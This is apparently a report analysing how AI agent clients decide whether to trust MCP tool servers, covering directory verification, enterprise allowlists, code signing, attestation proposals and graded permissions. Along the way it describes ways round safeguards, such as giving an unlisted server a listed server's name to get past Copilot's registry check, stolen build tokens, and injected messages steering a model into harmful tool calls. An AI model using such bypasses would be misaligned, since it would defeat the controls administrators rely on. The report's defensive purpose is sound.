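Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. It may then select servers that look especially useful for "Verified" status, which requires reviewers to test every tool. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* described a Verified connector as one the company had reviewed "for quality and security". Anthropic now says that it has tested the tools for quality and compatibility, and that verification is not a security audit. The newer wording more accurately describes what the testing can show, but it also means that even the directory's highest label does not establish that a connector is secure, which is what a cautious user would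 most want to know.

The label has little effect on permissions. Tools from Community and Verified connectors get the same access, but only Verified connectors can show embedded websites inside Claude.

OpenAI, which opened submissions in December 2025, asks for more evidence about the publisher than Anthropic does. It rejects submissions under a business name it has not verified, and the publisher must prove control of the server's domain by placing a code on it. If a plugin includes a server, the publisher also supplies five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should decline, along with a test account if the server requires a login. Anthropic requires developers to own or control the addresses their software connects to but does not ask for technical proof of domain ownership.

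Both directories check annotations, which could help clients decide when to believe a server's labels. Anthropic requires a title and the applicable read-only or destructive label on every tool, and it rejects tools that mix safe and unsafe operations. OpenAI makes publishers justify their labels and lists a mismatch between label and behaviour as a common reason for rejection. If a reviewer has tested a tool and confirmed that it is read-only, a client has a better reason to skip the approval prompt than the publisher's word alone.

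That reason is weaker for Anthropic's Community connectors, because a scan of a tool's definition cannot show what the remote program does when someone calls the tool. Even a thorough test covers only the version of the server that the reviewer saw. OpenAI keeps the approved definition of each tool but no copy of the server behind it, and it acknowledges that changes to the server "take effect before a scan can discover or approve them".

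### Lists that administrators enforce

A catalogue is usually only a list of recommendations, because users can still add other servers. An organisation can go further and block every server that isn't on an allowlist, if its clients can check whether a server is listed.

At companies that use GitHub Copilot, an administrator can enter the address of the company's own registry and then choose between two settings. Under "Allow all", the default, Copilot recommends the servers in that registry, but developers can run any others. Under "Registry only", Copilot blocks servers that the registry does not list.

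The weak point is how Copilot matches a server to the list. In November 2025, GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* said that VS Code checked a remote server's name and address but only a local server's name. GitHub advised companies with strict security requirements to list remote servers only. According to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, Copilot now matches both kinds by name or identifier only. A developer can therefore edit a configuration file to give an unlisted server the name of a listed one. Copilot also cannot yet stop a developer from installing an unlisted server.

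"Registry only" may still prevent honest mistakes, since it shows developers which servers the company has approved. It will not stop a developer who wants to get around the rules, or a malicious project whose configuration file gives its server a familiar name.

GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* now recommends a managed settings file instead of the registry method, which it describes as a preview that GitHub is not prioritising for development. The file lets an administrator set rules that users cannot override, including lists of allowed and blocked servers. These lists became generally available in August 2026 for VS Code, Copilot's command-line tool and the Copilot app, according to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026).

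In this file, the administrator identifies a remote server by its address and a local one by the exact command that starts it. The client converts addresses to a standard form before comparing them, so a user cannot get around a rule by writing the same address differently. The administrator can also list a server by name, but GitHub describes this as a convenience, not a security control, because users choose the names. If several levels of a company set allowlists, a server has to be on all of them, and a block at any level cannot be overridden. The client also blocks a server whose configuration it cannot verify.

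GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* documents some remaining gaps. An administrator cannot block Copilot's built-in servers, such as GitHub's own. When Copilot runs in the cloud, the lists do not cover servers that a project defines in a custom agent profile, although the company can use a firewall to stop any that need access to a blocked domain.

An exact match on the command does not ensure that the same code runs each time. GitHub's sample file allows a command that fetches the latest version of a package, so an administrator who copies the file approves future versions too. Pinning the version would mean updating the list for each new release.

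Anthropic's Claude Code offers similar lists and a stricter alternative. By default, users can connect any server. With an allowlist, they can still add servers themselves, but each one must match an entry. Under the stricter option, an administrator installs a file containing a complete set of servers, and Claude Code then refuses nearly all others, including those that arrive with plugins (Anthropic documentation).

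An administrator can easily misconfigure the ordinary allowlist. Unless the administrator turns on a separate option, Claude Code combines the company's allowlist with the user's own, so users can approve additional servers. Users can also get around an allowlist that contains only names, because they can call any server "github". Once the list contains at least one address, every remote server must match a listed address. Similarly, once it contains at least one command, every local server must match a listed command.

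Command matching in Claude Code also ignores environment variables. It compares only the command and its arguments, so a familiar command can pass an administrator's list even when combined with the kind of setting that Oasis Security exploited in VS Code. Anthropic suggests defining the server in the complete set, where the administrator fixes the variables too.

Administrators have one clear advantage over public registries because they can withdraw a server from people who already use it. If a company provides a server through Claude Code's managed settings and later removes it, running interactive sessions disconnect from it once they read the change. The official registry only marks a record as deleted, and the operators of downstream catalogues decide how to respond. When a server's address changes in Anthropic's directory, existing connections stay on the old address. The claim that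 a reviewer can protect everyone at once is therefore much more credible when the reviewer also controls the clients.

### Gatekeeping, delay and false assurance

Whoever runs a popular directory has considerable power over which servers people find. Anthropic's terms allow it to refuse or remove any software at any time and for any reason, and OpenAI reserves the right to do so without notice. Some of the rules also cover more than whether a server is honest. Anthropic's directory, for example, excludes servers that transfer money and those that exist mainly to generate images with AI. A publisher whose product depends on a directory might reasonably worry that the operator can change the rules alone.

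The companies can answer some of the criticism. Anthropic does not charge for listings or give favoured partners faster review, and users can add an unlisted server themselves if they have its address. OpenAI lets publishers appeal against a rejection. The official registry is open to nearly everyone, and its maintainers publish a standard that anyone can use to build a competing catalogue.

These replies help individuals more than employees, who may not be able to add anything outside the company's list. But an employer has a good claim to decide which programs can read its data, and it can reduce the burden on staff. GitHub's managed settings let a company give individual teams their own lists, and on Claude's Team plan, a member can ask an owner to enable a connector with one click.

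Delay is a more practical complaint. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a review time. A developer who writes a small server for three colleagues has little to gain from waiting for review, and the official registry does not accept private servers. A company can list such a server in its own registry, but someone has to maintain the list.

Automatic checks shorten the wait, but usually by examining less. Anthropic can list a server after a scan because it reserves the slower tests for the servers it expects to be most useful. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means that obscure servers get the least scrutiny, and those are the ones users know least about themselves.

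False assurance is harder to answer. A user who sees a checkmark may assume that an expert has found the server safe, even if, according to the directory's documentation, the reviewer tested only whether the tools work. Experience with company names in browsers suggests that accurate small print will not correct this assumption for most people. A registry can make a more limited promise and keep it, as the official one does with names, but the client must then use the listing only for what it proves. For instance, the client could use a verified name to warn about an impostor without skipping prompts for every server that has a verified name.

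Relying on a single list also means that one mistake can affect everyone who uses it, and the list becomes a target for attackers. OSV's *CVE-2026-44429* describes a flaw in the official registry's website that let anyone who could publish a server plant a record that ran code in visitors' browsers. The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

Finally, a review covers only what the reviewer examined. Dartmouth's rule allows new users to install an approved connector until its scope changes, but a developer can change what a tool does without requesting wider access. For a local server, a name on a list also can't show users that the package on their machine contains the code the reviewer read.

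## The view that servers should prove their origin with signatures

Cryptographic signatures can help a client confirm that the package it received is the one a reviewer approved. Under this view, a client should trust a server only if it can verify who published the server and, ideally, which source code the server came from. Software does the checking, so it doesn't depend on anyone reading a dialog.

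The protocol gives clients no built-in way to verify that a tool's definition or code has stayed the same since approval, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol. Anyone who wants signatures has to add them through package registries, the client's own software or an extension to the protocol.

### How a code signature works

Suppose Alice wants to sign her weather server before releasing it. Her computer first runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. If one letter of the program changes, the hash changes completely. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so a user who knows the right hash can tell whether the file has changed. But an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the published hash too.

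To prevent this, Alice generates a pair of keys. She signs the hash with the private key, which she keeps secret, and lets anyone have the public key. A client computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if the file has changed, and an attacker without the private key cannot make a new signature that passes.

The client also needs to know that the public key belongs to Alice. On Windows, a certificate authority confirms this, as Kim, Kwon and Dumitras explain in *Certified Malware* (2017). The authority checks a publisher's identity and issues a certificate containing the publisher's name and public key, signed with the authority's key. A second authority may vouch for the first, but the chain of authorities has to end with one the user's system already trusts.

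If a thief steals Alice's private key, the authority can revoke her certificate and publish the revocation for clients to check. Publishers can add a timestamp from an independent service to show when they signed a program, so that the program stays valid after the certificate expires. When the authority revokes a certificate, it has to choose the date from which the revocation applies, because programs timestamped before that date also stay valid. Some malware will still pass the check if the date is too late, but setting it too early will make legitimate programs fail.

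### From a source commit to the client's check

A developer's signature shows that she released a file, but not that the file was built from the source code she published. A build attestation links the file to that code. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, can produce an attestation without requiring the developer to keep a signing key secure for years.

GitHub's own MCP server is a working example. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* explains how ToolHive, the company's program for running servers, checks it:

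1. A developer commits a change to the server's public source repository.
2. GitHub's build service runs the repository's publishing script on one of GitHub's machines. The script produces a container image, which packages the server with the software it needs.
3. GitHub confirms to Sigstore which repository and script are running, and Sigstore issues a certificate that soon expires.
4. The build service signs an attestation that links the image's hash to the repository and the script. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that is designed to make later changes detectable.
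5. When a user asks to run the server, ToolHive computes the image's hash and looks for a matching attestation.
6. ToolHive verifies the signature and compares the attestation with the repository, script, type of build machine and source of identity that it expects for this server.

By default, ToolHive uses the "warn" setting, which means it reports a failed check but runs the server anyway. Under "enabled" it refuses to run the server, and under "disabled" it skips the check. Stacklok recommends "enabled" for production use and describes "warn" as good for migration. A user who keeps the default and ignores the warning gets no protection from the signature.

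The last comparison also depends on someone deciding which repository is the right one, which a signature can't establish. An attacker can build a malicious server in their own repository and get a valid attestation for it. ToolHive can reject that server as an impostor only because its curated registry records the right repository. Someone therefore still has to choose the servers, and signing lets a client check that it has received the one they chose.

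### What the checks leave open

Each kind of evidence supports a fairly narrow conclusion.

| Evidence | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one with the expected hash | Who made the file |
| Signature | Someone with the private key signed this exact file | Whose key it is, and whether a thief used it |
| Certificate | An authority linked the key to a name | Whether the authority checked properly and the publisher is honest |
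| Build attestation | A particular build process made the file from a particular source | Whether the source and the build process were safe |

Proof of origin does not mean that a server is harmless or well written. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that a validly signed tool can do its advertised job while leaking the user's data. Similarly, a signature on a tool's read-only label proves who made the label, but not that it is accurate.

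An attack in May 2026 showed the limits of build attestations. Attackers released malicious versions of TanStack, a popular family of web-development packages, through the project's own build process. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* counts 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, one of which had more than 12.7 million downloads a week. Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, the firm that detected the attack, reports that the attackers hijacked the tokens that prove the build process's identity. The packages carried valid attestations at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a framework that grades the security of software builds. The attestations were accurate, because the real build process had made the files. A client that skipped its other checks for attested packages would have let the malware in.

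Similarly, an attestation for Alice's package does not cover its dependencies, the outside packages it needs to run, when the package manager downloads them separately during installation. *Codebase-Memory* (2026) describes a code-search server whose developers reduce this risk by including outside libraries in their own source and checking 72 library files against recorded hashes. They also sign each release through Sigstore, attach a build attestation and explain how users can verify both. To their knowledge, few open-source MCP servers do as much.

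Remote servers are even harder to verify, because the client has no copy of the program to hash. The operator could publish a signed release and run different code.

### Proposals for the protocol

Several researchers have proposed adding signatures to the protocol or to the registries that supply its servers. Their designs differ mainly in what they sign.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that publishers sign each tool's definition, including its description, input format, version and required permissions. The client would verify the signature before showing the tool to the model or the user. It would also store the version and hash that the user approved, and ask for approval again if either changed. In a variant based on OAuth, a standard for granting limited access to accounts, a trusted identity provider would issue a signed token for each version of a tool.

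Signatures would make it hard to impersonate a known publisher, provided the client has the publisher's real key. They offer less protection against a publisher who changes a tool's code but not its definition. *ETDI* gives the example of a wallpaper tool that starts uploading financial documents while still labelled version 1.0. If the definition stays the same, so does its hash, and the change doesn't trigger a new approval request. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the definition could also include a hash of the tool's underlying interface, but a program's behavior can change while its interface stays the same. They have published code to show that the design is feasible but report no measurements of how well it stops attacks.

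A second design covers both the package and the registry that supplied it. McCann (2026) proposes it in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* to prevent an attack called dependency confusion. The attacker publishes a package in a public registry with the same name as a company's private package and a higher version number. A build system that searches both the public registry and the company's own may choose the attacker's package. In 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that this worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

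In McCann's system, the publisher signs the package. The registry then checks the signature, the contents and the publisher's right to use the name, and adds its own signature. The company records which registry's key is valid for its package names, and its software rejects packages with those names from anywhere else. McCann compared eight existing package systems, including the ones that supply many local MCP servers.

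| Package system | Publisher's signature or nearest equivalent | Registry's countersignature |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Optional, through Sigstore | None |
| PyPI (Python) | Attestations through Sigstore | None |
| Cargo (Rust) | Separate auditing tool | None |
| Hex.pm (Erlang and Elixir) | Signed package | Registry's name in the signed data |
| Go modules | Public log of package hashes | None |
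| Docker and similar containers | Separate signing tools | None |
| NuGet (.NET) | Author's certificate | Optional |
| Maven (Java) | PGP signature | None |

According to McCann, none of the eight combines a requirement for signatures from both parties with a check of the registry's signature on installation. The criteria are the features of McCann's own system, so the table shows how the others differ from it but does not show which is safest. Full verification typically took between one and two milliseconds on an Apple processor, so computing time is not much of an obstacle. But McCann's design has no way to revoke a stolen key, and it does not catch packages with misleadingly similar names. It also cannot stop an attacker who wins the trust of an honest project, as happened with the compression software xz in 2024.

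*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that the software company Enclawed already ships. Before using a server, the client fetches a small signed document from a standard address on the server's domain. The document states the sensitivity level of the data the server may handle, such as "internal" or "restricted". The client checks that the signature comes from a key on its own fixed list, that the key is allowed to sign for that level, and that the level is high enough for the task. If the document lists permitted domains, the client also checks that the server is on one of them. The stricter edition of Enclawed's software blocks the connection if a check fails, while the open edition only warns.

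Even after the server passes, the client can call only the tools on an allowlist that the operator wrote for that server. In Metere's main example, an agent connected to Google's Gmail server can search messages and create drafts, but the client refuses a call to delete everything, even if the server offers such a tool and the model tries to call it. But Google does not publish the signed document, so the client relies on a configuration that was signed on the client's side. That signature shows that someone authorised the connection, but gives no information about the code Google runs. In this example, the allowlist protects the mailbox, and it would work without any signature from Google.

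All 48 of Metere's tests pass. In a larger trial, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names intended to get past the allowlist, along with 14,378 forged documents, and the software rejected them all. As Metere points out, this result doesn't depend on the model's skill, because the client accepts only exact names and the model has no signing key. The trial therefore shows that the software performs these checks correctly, but not how much harm it would prevent in practice. The 48 tests were arguably more useful, because they exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied documents to domains.

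*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes a certificate that lists the protocol features a server may use. Its extension, AttestMCP, also authenticates every message, labels text that comes from a server, and asks the user before data passes from one server to another. In tests on 847 attack scenarios with three models from 2024, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. The extension added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message.

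That large improvement is for the whole package, and signatures may have contributed little of it. When a compromised server tried to misuse another server, AttestMCP cut the success rate from 61.3% to 8.7%. Maloyan and Namiot report the same 8.7% for just banning data from passing between servers, although the ban cut task completion from 94.2% to 61.8%. They assume that users read the authorisation prompts carefully, but acknowledge that real users may not. The example certificate lists only broad features such as "tools" and "resources", so a client couldn't use it to check whether a particular tool is read-only.

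### Who would certify the servers

A signature is useful only if the client knows which keys to accept. Maloyan and Namiot compare three ways to organise the authority that issues certificates:

- A single central authority is simple to run and can revoke certificates easily, but everyone depends on it.
- In a federation, the companies behind the main clients, such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains, would each run an authority and recognise the others' certificates. No single failure would affect everyone, but the companies would have to coordinate.
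- In a web of trust, there is no central authority and participants vouch for one another, which leaves users with difficult judgements to make.

Maloyan and Namiot choose the federation. Commercial publishers would prove that they control a domain, and open-source developers would link their certificate to a package-registry account. The official registry already collects much the same evidence through namespace verification. A certificate would make the evidence easier for a client to check, but it would still provide little information about an unknown publisher. A federation would also let the companies that make clients decide which servers get certificates, and some of those companies offer their own servers.

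Metere avoids a common authority by letting each operator choose which keys to accept. That suits a bank with security staff, but most individuals have no basis for choosing. One organisation's approval also has no effect elsewhere, so Metere wants the protocol's maintainers to adopt a standard document. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by proposing a shared identity system for users, agents and model services as well as servers.

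### How many servers have an attestation

Few servers offer a client anything to verify. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) reports on MCP Observatory, a site Schipper built to index and scan servers. On 6 September 2026, it listed 74,101 servers, of which 5,143 were published to npm or PyPI. Of those, 2,122 had a build attestation, which is 41% of the packaged servers but less than 3% of all the servers listed.

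The lower figure probably understates how well attestations cover the servers people use. It gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a server with thousands of users, and most of the projects counted are code repositories that nobody has published as a package. Schipper's claim that these offer nothing cryptographic to check is too broad. GitHub's server has an attestation for its container image, and *Codebase-Memory* offers signed programs that users download directly. A count based on npm and PyPI can miss both.

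An attestation also makes no difference if nobody checks it. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% told users to run code directly from a GitHub address without verifying it.

Strict rules are hard to adopt while so few servers have attestations. A client that blocked every server without one would exclude most of those Schipper counted, including many that are presumably harmless. This helps explain why ToolHive warns by default and AttestMCP would start by accepting unsigned servers with a warning. But as Maloyan and Namiot concede, users will keep accepting unsigned servers if most servers remain unsigned, and the extension will then do little for them. Publishers also have little reason to sign while clients accept unsigned servers.

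### What happened with signed Windows software

Microsoft's Authenticode has been a long test of signatures on ordinary Windows programs and on ActiveX controls, small programs that Internet Explorer could install from web pages. Like local MCP servers, these controls could run with the user's full rights, and users often installed them for a single feature. The signature identified a control's publisher but did not limit what the control could do.

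Even the name on a certificate could be wrong. In January 2001, the certificate authority VeriSign issued two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there. Kim and colleagues attribute this to human error in VeriSign's identity check.

To find out how attackers got valid signatures, Kim and colleagues searched antivirus records for malware signed with Authenticode. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it, so they found only the most obvious cases. Of these files, 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. Attackers had probably stolen the keys for 72 of the certificates. They had obtained another 22 by impersonating real companies, including a Korean delivery firm, and five through shell companies. Attackers can also buy certificates. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018)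 studied four leading sellers in that underground trade.

Some security software checked files less carefully if they had a signature. Kim and colleagues copied signatures from legitimate programs onto known ransomware. The signatures were invalid because they didn't match the files, yet 34 antivirus products missed at least one sample that they had detected without the signature. An agent client that skipped approval prompts for signed servers would similarly be relaxing its checks because of a signature. Even verifying the signature correctly would not help if the attacker had signed the server with a stolen key.

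Only about one in 67 of the malware samples that Symantec's antivirus software detected had a signature of any kind. But attackers have little reason to obtain a certificate if they can infect people without one, so the share of signed malware may rise when systems start to require signatures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* that something similar happened after 2012, possibly because Windows had tightened its checks. Malicious samples signed with certificates from legitimate authorities were about four times as common in 2017–2023 as in the previous seven years.

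### Accountability and revocation

Supporters of signing can accept this history because they claim only that signatures make publishers accountable and let authorities withdraw trust when something goes wrong, not that signed software is safe. An attacker who has to steal a key or set up a company faces more effort and risk than one who can publish anonymously. Investigators who find one malicious program can also look for others signed with the same key.

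The Windows evidence only partly supports this. When attackers sign with a stolen key, the signature identifies the key's owner. Five of the eight affected publishers who replied to Kim and colleagues had not known that anyone was misusing their certificates. Kim and colleagues suggested a public record of signatures so that others could spot abuse. Sigstore's log now provides one for software signed through Sigstore, and a publisher who monitors the log could notice a release they did not make.

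Revocation has worked poorly. At the time of the 2017 study, authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. In seven cases, they set the revocation date too late, so the malware's signature stayed valid. *The Broken Shield*, a later study by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, also found delays in revoking certificates and failures to tell clients about revocations, so some clients still trusted revoked certificates.

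The problem has persisted. Zhao and colleagues found 11,797 certificates from public authorities that attackers had used to sign malware, and the authorities had revoked only 17.56% of them. The 2017 figure was 24%, but the two studies selected malware differently, so the difference does not establish a decline. More than 91,000 malware samples still passed Microsoft's signature check. Some attackers had obtained several certificates under the same or slightly different names so that they could continue after one was revoked.

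Agent clients could do better than Windows, which has to allow for programs that start without an internet connection. An agent client is usually online and could check for revocations each time it starts a server. Maloyan and Namiot propose that authorities revoke a certificate within four hours in an emergency and within 24 hours otherwise, and that clients get updated information every hour. Nobody yet runs such a system, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that these targets would burden an ecosystem that depends on volunteers. Metere's system lets keys expire but has no online revocation service for stolen ones.

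Sigstore avoids some of the difficulty because its certificates expire quickly, which makes a stolen key much less useful. But a malicious release signed before the certificate expires keeps its valid attestation, as the TanStack packages did. To protect people who have already installed such a release, someone has to identify it as malicious, and their clients have to stop running it.

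## Turning evidence of origin into graded permissions

A client that has verified a server's origin still has to decide what the server may do. Supporters of graduated trust think these permissions should depend on what the client has found out about the server. A company that wrote its own payroll server and runs it behind its own login has little reason to treat it like a package that a stranger uploaded last week.

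The difference matters most for labels that make the client less cautious. If the payroll server labels its "list_holidays" tool read-only, the client can reasonably run it without a prompt, because the label's writers work for the company and gain nothing by deceiving it. If they made a mistake, the company can find and fix it. The company has no such assurance about the stranger's label. In their March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers conclude that policy can be based on labels from a company's own server, while labels from an unknown server are "informational at best".

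If a client applies one rule to every server, a strict rule makes staff repeatedly approve harmless payroll lookups, while a lenient one lets the stranger's package run without prompts too. The maintainers also report that, among the protocol's users, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies want more labels than the protocol offers. Graduated trust appeals mainly to the companies, which already know where many of their servers came from.

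### When a prompt is worth its cost

Suppose the model wants to call a tool, and the client can either run the call or ask the user first. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the call is harmful.
- L is the loss if a harmful call goes through.
- d is the chance that the user, when asked, catches a harmful call and refuses it.
- c is the cost of asking, which is mostly the user's time and attention.

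If the client runs the call without asking, the average loss is p × L. If it asks, it pays c every time, but the average loss falls to p × L × (1 − d). Asking is therefore the better choice when:

p × L × d > c

This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, and the specification does not contain it. Evidence of origin enters through p.

The figures in this example and the values of p in the table are invented. A harmful call costs $500, the user catches half of such calls, and each prompt takes ten cents' worth of the user's time. A prompt then prevents an average loss of p × $250, which exceeds ten cents when p is above 1 in 2,500.

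| Server | Chance that a call is harmful | Average loss a prompt prevents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's internal server | 1 in 100,000 | $0.0025 | Run |
| Signed server from a known vendor | 1 in 10,000 | $0.025 | Run |
| Unknown package | 1 in 500 | $0.50 | Ask |

With the same figures for d and c, the client should ask about the unknown package's calls once the possible loss passes $100. The threshold is $2,000 for the vendor's server and $20,000 for the internal server, so origin affects the decision only when the possible loss is between $100 and $20,000. If a tool can erase a production database worth $50,000, the client should ask regardless of who wrote the server. If the worst outcome costs $5, it need not ask about any of them.

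A believable read-only label lowers L because the tool cannot delete anything, although it might still leak what it reads. From an unknown package, the same label may be a slightly bad sign. Suppose that one unknown package in 100 is malicious, that every malicious package labels its tools read-only, and that half of the honest ones do. Then about one in 50 of the labelled packages is malicious, twice the original share. The label still makes an accidental deletion by an honest tool less likely, but it does not protect against a dishonest publisher.

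The value of d depends partly on the client. If it asks so often that users stop reading the prompts, d might fall from 0.5 to 0.05. The threshold then rises to 1 in 250, and the rule no longer justifies asking about the unknown package. The call still carries an average loss of $1, so blocking it makes sense if it is worth less than that to the user. Even with an attentive user, asking leaves an average loss of 50 cents and the prompt costs another ten cents, so a call worth less than 60 cents is better blocked.

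The rule counts only harm that a prompt can prevent, so it excludes anything a malicious local server does as it starts. Deciding whether to start the server requires a separate judgement, with a larger L.

Part of p does not depend on the publisher. Suppose the internal server can send mail and the agent has just read messages from outsiders. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of those messages has steered the model into a harmful call, the client should ask, even though the company wrote the server. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest rules such as blocking open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. A client that grades servers by origin would need such rules too.

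The example also assumes that origin changes p by a factor of 200 between the internal server and the unknown package. The case for graduated trust depends heavily on whether real differences are anywhere near that large, which is an empirical question.

### How to combine several signals

A client may have evidence that a server has a valid signature, that a registry has verified its name, and that many people use it. The client can combine these signals in at least three ways. With ordered tiers, each level of permission has its own list of requirements. A weakest-signal rule rates a server by its lowest score on any signal. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

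The three methods can disagree about the same server. In the next example, also invented, each signal gets a score from 0 to 100. The weighted sum counts the signature for 40%, the verified name for 20% and popularity for 40%, and a server needs a total of 60 before the client relies on its read-only labels. The weakest-signal rule requires at least 60 on every signal, and the tier rule requires a signature and a verified name.

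| Server | Signature | Verified name | Popularity | Weighted sum | Weakest signal | Ordered tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established vendor | 100 | 100 | 90 | 96, believed | 90, believed | Believed |
| New vendor | 100 | 100 | 10 | 64, believed | 10, not believed | Believed |
| Popular unsigned server | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60, believed | 0, not believed | Not believed |

Under the weighted sum, the unsigned server passes because its popularity makes up for the missing signature. This is a mistake because popularity shows only that many people have used something under this name. Without a signature or a known hash, the client can't tell whether the file it received is the one those people used, so an attacker who replaces the file benefits from the original's popularity.

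A designer can prevent this by giving the signature more weight. A server without a signature can score at most 100 minus the signature's weight, so a weight above 40 would keep every unsigned server below 60 points. The signature would then be a requirement, and it would be clearer to write it as one.

Adding up evidence works when the signals are independent, because their effects on the odds of malice multiply and a sum of logarithms gives the right answer. But signals about servers often overlap. Sorting a catalogue by popularity makes popular servers easier to find and brings them more users, so a score that counts both catalogue position and number of users partly counts the same thing twice. Attackers also choose which signals to fake, so a high download count becomes weaker evidence once publishers know that a client rewards it.

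The weakest-signal rule prevents a strong signal from making up for a weak one, but it rates the new vendor, which has proved its identity, the same as an anonymous upload. Learning more about a server can also lower its rating but never raise it. The rule works best when every condition is necessary. GitHub's managed settings apply the same logic to allowlists, since a server has to appear on every list that covers the user.

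Ordered tiers are coarse, and somebody has to decide which requirements belong to which tier. Their practical advantage is that a client can explain the result in terms a user or publisher can act on, such as "this server has no signature" rather than "this server scored 58". It seems most defensible to set firm requirements for identity, then score qualities that vary by degree, such as how well the publisher maintains the code.

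### A trust score for registered tools

Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025), in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*, propose a system along these lines. Tool squatting means registering a deceptive tool, or misrepresenting a real one, so that agents use it by mistake. To prevent this, an administrator must register every tool and agent, and agents can find only registered tools. The registry calculates a trust score for each tool, for example from 0 to 100.

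The score depends on whether the tool's version is current, how serious the known vulnerabilities in its dependencies are, how well the vendor has patched past problems, and whether attackers appear to be exploiting the tool. The registry recalculates the score when this information changes.

In one example, an agent wants to use a text summariser with a score of 92. The agent first proves its identity. The system then checks that the tool is on the agent's list, that company policy allows this use, and that the score meets the policy's minimum. If so, the agent receives a short-lived credential for this tool. Unlike a one-time review, this system can respond to flaws found later. If researchers found a serious flaw in one of the summariser's libraries, the summariser's score could fall below the minimum, and the agent's next request would fail without an administrator editing a list.

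However, the score measures maintenance, not honesty. A malicious publisher who kept every library up to date could score well, while a small, finished tool that needs no updates might look neglected. An obscure tool may have no known vulnerabilities only because nobody has looked for any. The administrator's decision to register a tool is therefore the main defence against squatting, and Narajala and colleagues assume that the administrator is trustworthy. Yet in one of their own examples, a rogue administrator registers a fake code scanner and gives it access to all of a company's repositories. They suggest two-person review as one safeguard and acknowledge that requiring approval could create a bottleneck.

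The paper leaves the scoring formula and its weights to future work and reports no tests of the system against attacks. Until someone settles the formula, a minimum score of 80 has no fixed meaning, since two registries could score the same tool differently. A simple weighted sum would also let a good patching record offset a severe vulnerability that the vendor has not fixed.

### The on-device registry in Windows

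Microsoft has built graded treatment of servers into Windows. The Windows on-device agent registry lists servers that clients on the computer can find and use. Microsoft announced its plans in May 2025, and Thurrott's *Ignite 2025* reports that a public preview followed at the company's November conference. Microsoft still describes the registry as prerelease software.

Origin's *ODR* (2026), which reverse-engineered the preview, explains that a client using the registry starts a Windows program that acts as a go-between with the server. This program identifies the client, partly from its certificate, and checks whether the client may use the server. Windows then runs the server under a separate user account and passes messages between it and the client. At the time, this worked only in a test version of Windows, and users had to turn on an experimental setting.

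Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) listed five requirements that a server would have to meet to appear in the registry, and said that users would approve each combination of client and tool. The table compares those plans with Microsoft's later documentation for the preview.

| Plan in May 2025 | Documentation for the preview |
|---|---|
| Publishers must sign their code | Production releases of packaged servers need a certificate from Microsoft's trusted root programme |
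| Tool definitions cannot change while the server runs | The server's tools must match the list its publisher declared |
| Someone tests the server's interfaces for security | Not among the documented requirements; Microsoft's testing tools cover registration and function |
| Every server has a package identity | Servers without one are unavailable by default, but users can enable them |
| Servers declare the privileges they need | Servers declare the folders they want, and the user grants access |
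| Users approve each combination of client and tool | Users and administrators control which servers each agent can use |

Package identity separates the tiers. Windows gives this identity to applications installed in Microsoft's MSIX package format. In the preview, servers with package identity always run under the separate account. They can use the internet and can open the user's files with permission, but they cannot read the user's credentials or control the user's windows.

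Publishers can also distribute a server as an MCP bundle, a simpler format that does not provide a package identity. According to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle*, bundles cannot run under the separate account, so by default clients cannot reach them through the registry. To use one, the user must turn on a Windows setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". Microsoft says the setting is intended for testing and warns that it gives servers more access and privileges.

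In Windows, a server with a verified identity runs under tighter limits than a bundle does once the user has enabled it, whereas graduated trust is usually understood to give better-identified servers more freedom. A verified identity gets a server into the registry but does not exempt it from containment. Microsoft applies the same limits to the servers it supplies with Windows, of which Origin counted 11.

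The arrangement gives some publishers a reason to avoid the safer format. Microsoft tells developers who want their server to run in the user's own session to distribute it without a package identity. The user would then have to reduce the computer's protections, which should discourage most publishers of consumer software. But a publisher can also skip the registry. Origin notes that servers do not have to register with Windows. A client can still start unregistered servers in the ordinary way.

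File permissions weaken the grading further. When a server asks for access to folders such as Documents, Downloads or Pictures, Windows asks the user whether to allow it. The permission then applies to the client, so every server that the client uses can open those files, including the least trusted. If a user lets a well-known photo organiser read the Pictures folder, an obscure weather server connected to the same client can read it too, and can also send data over the internet.

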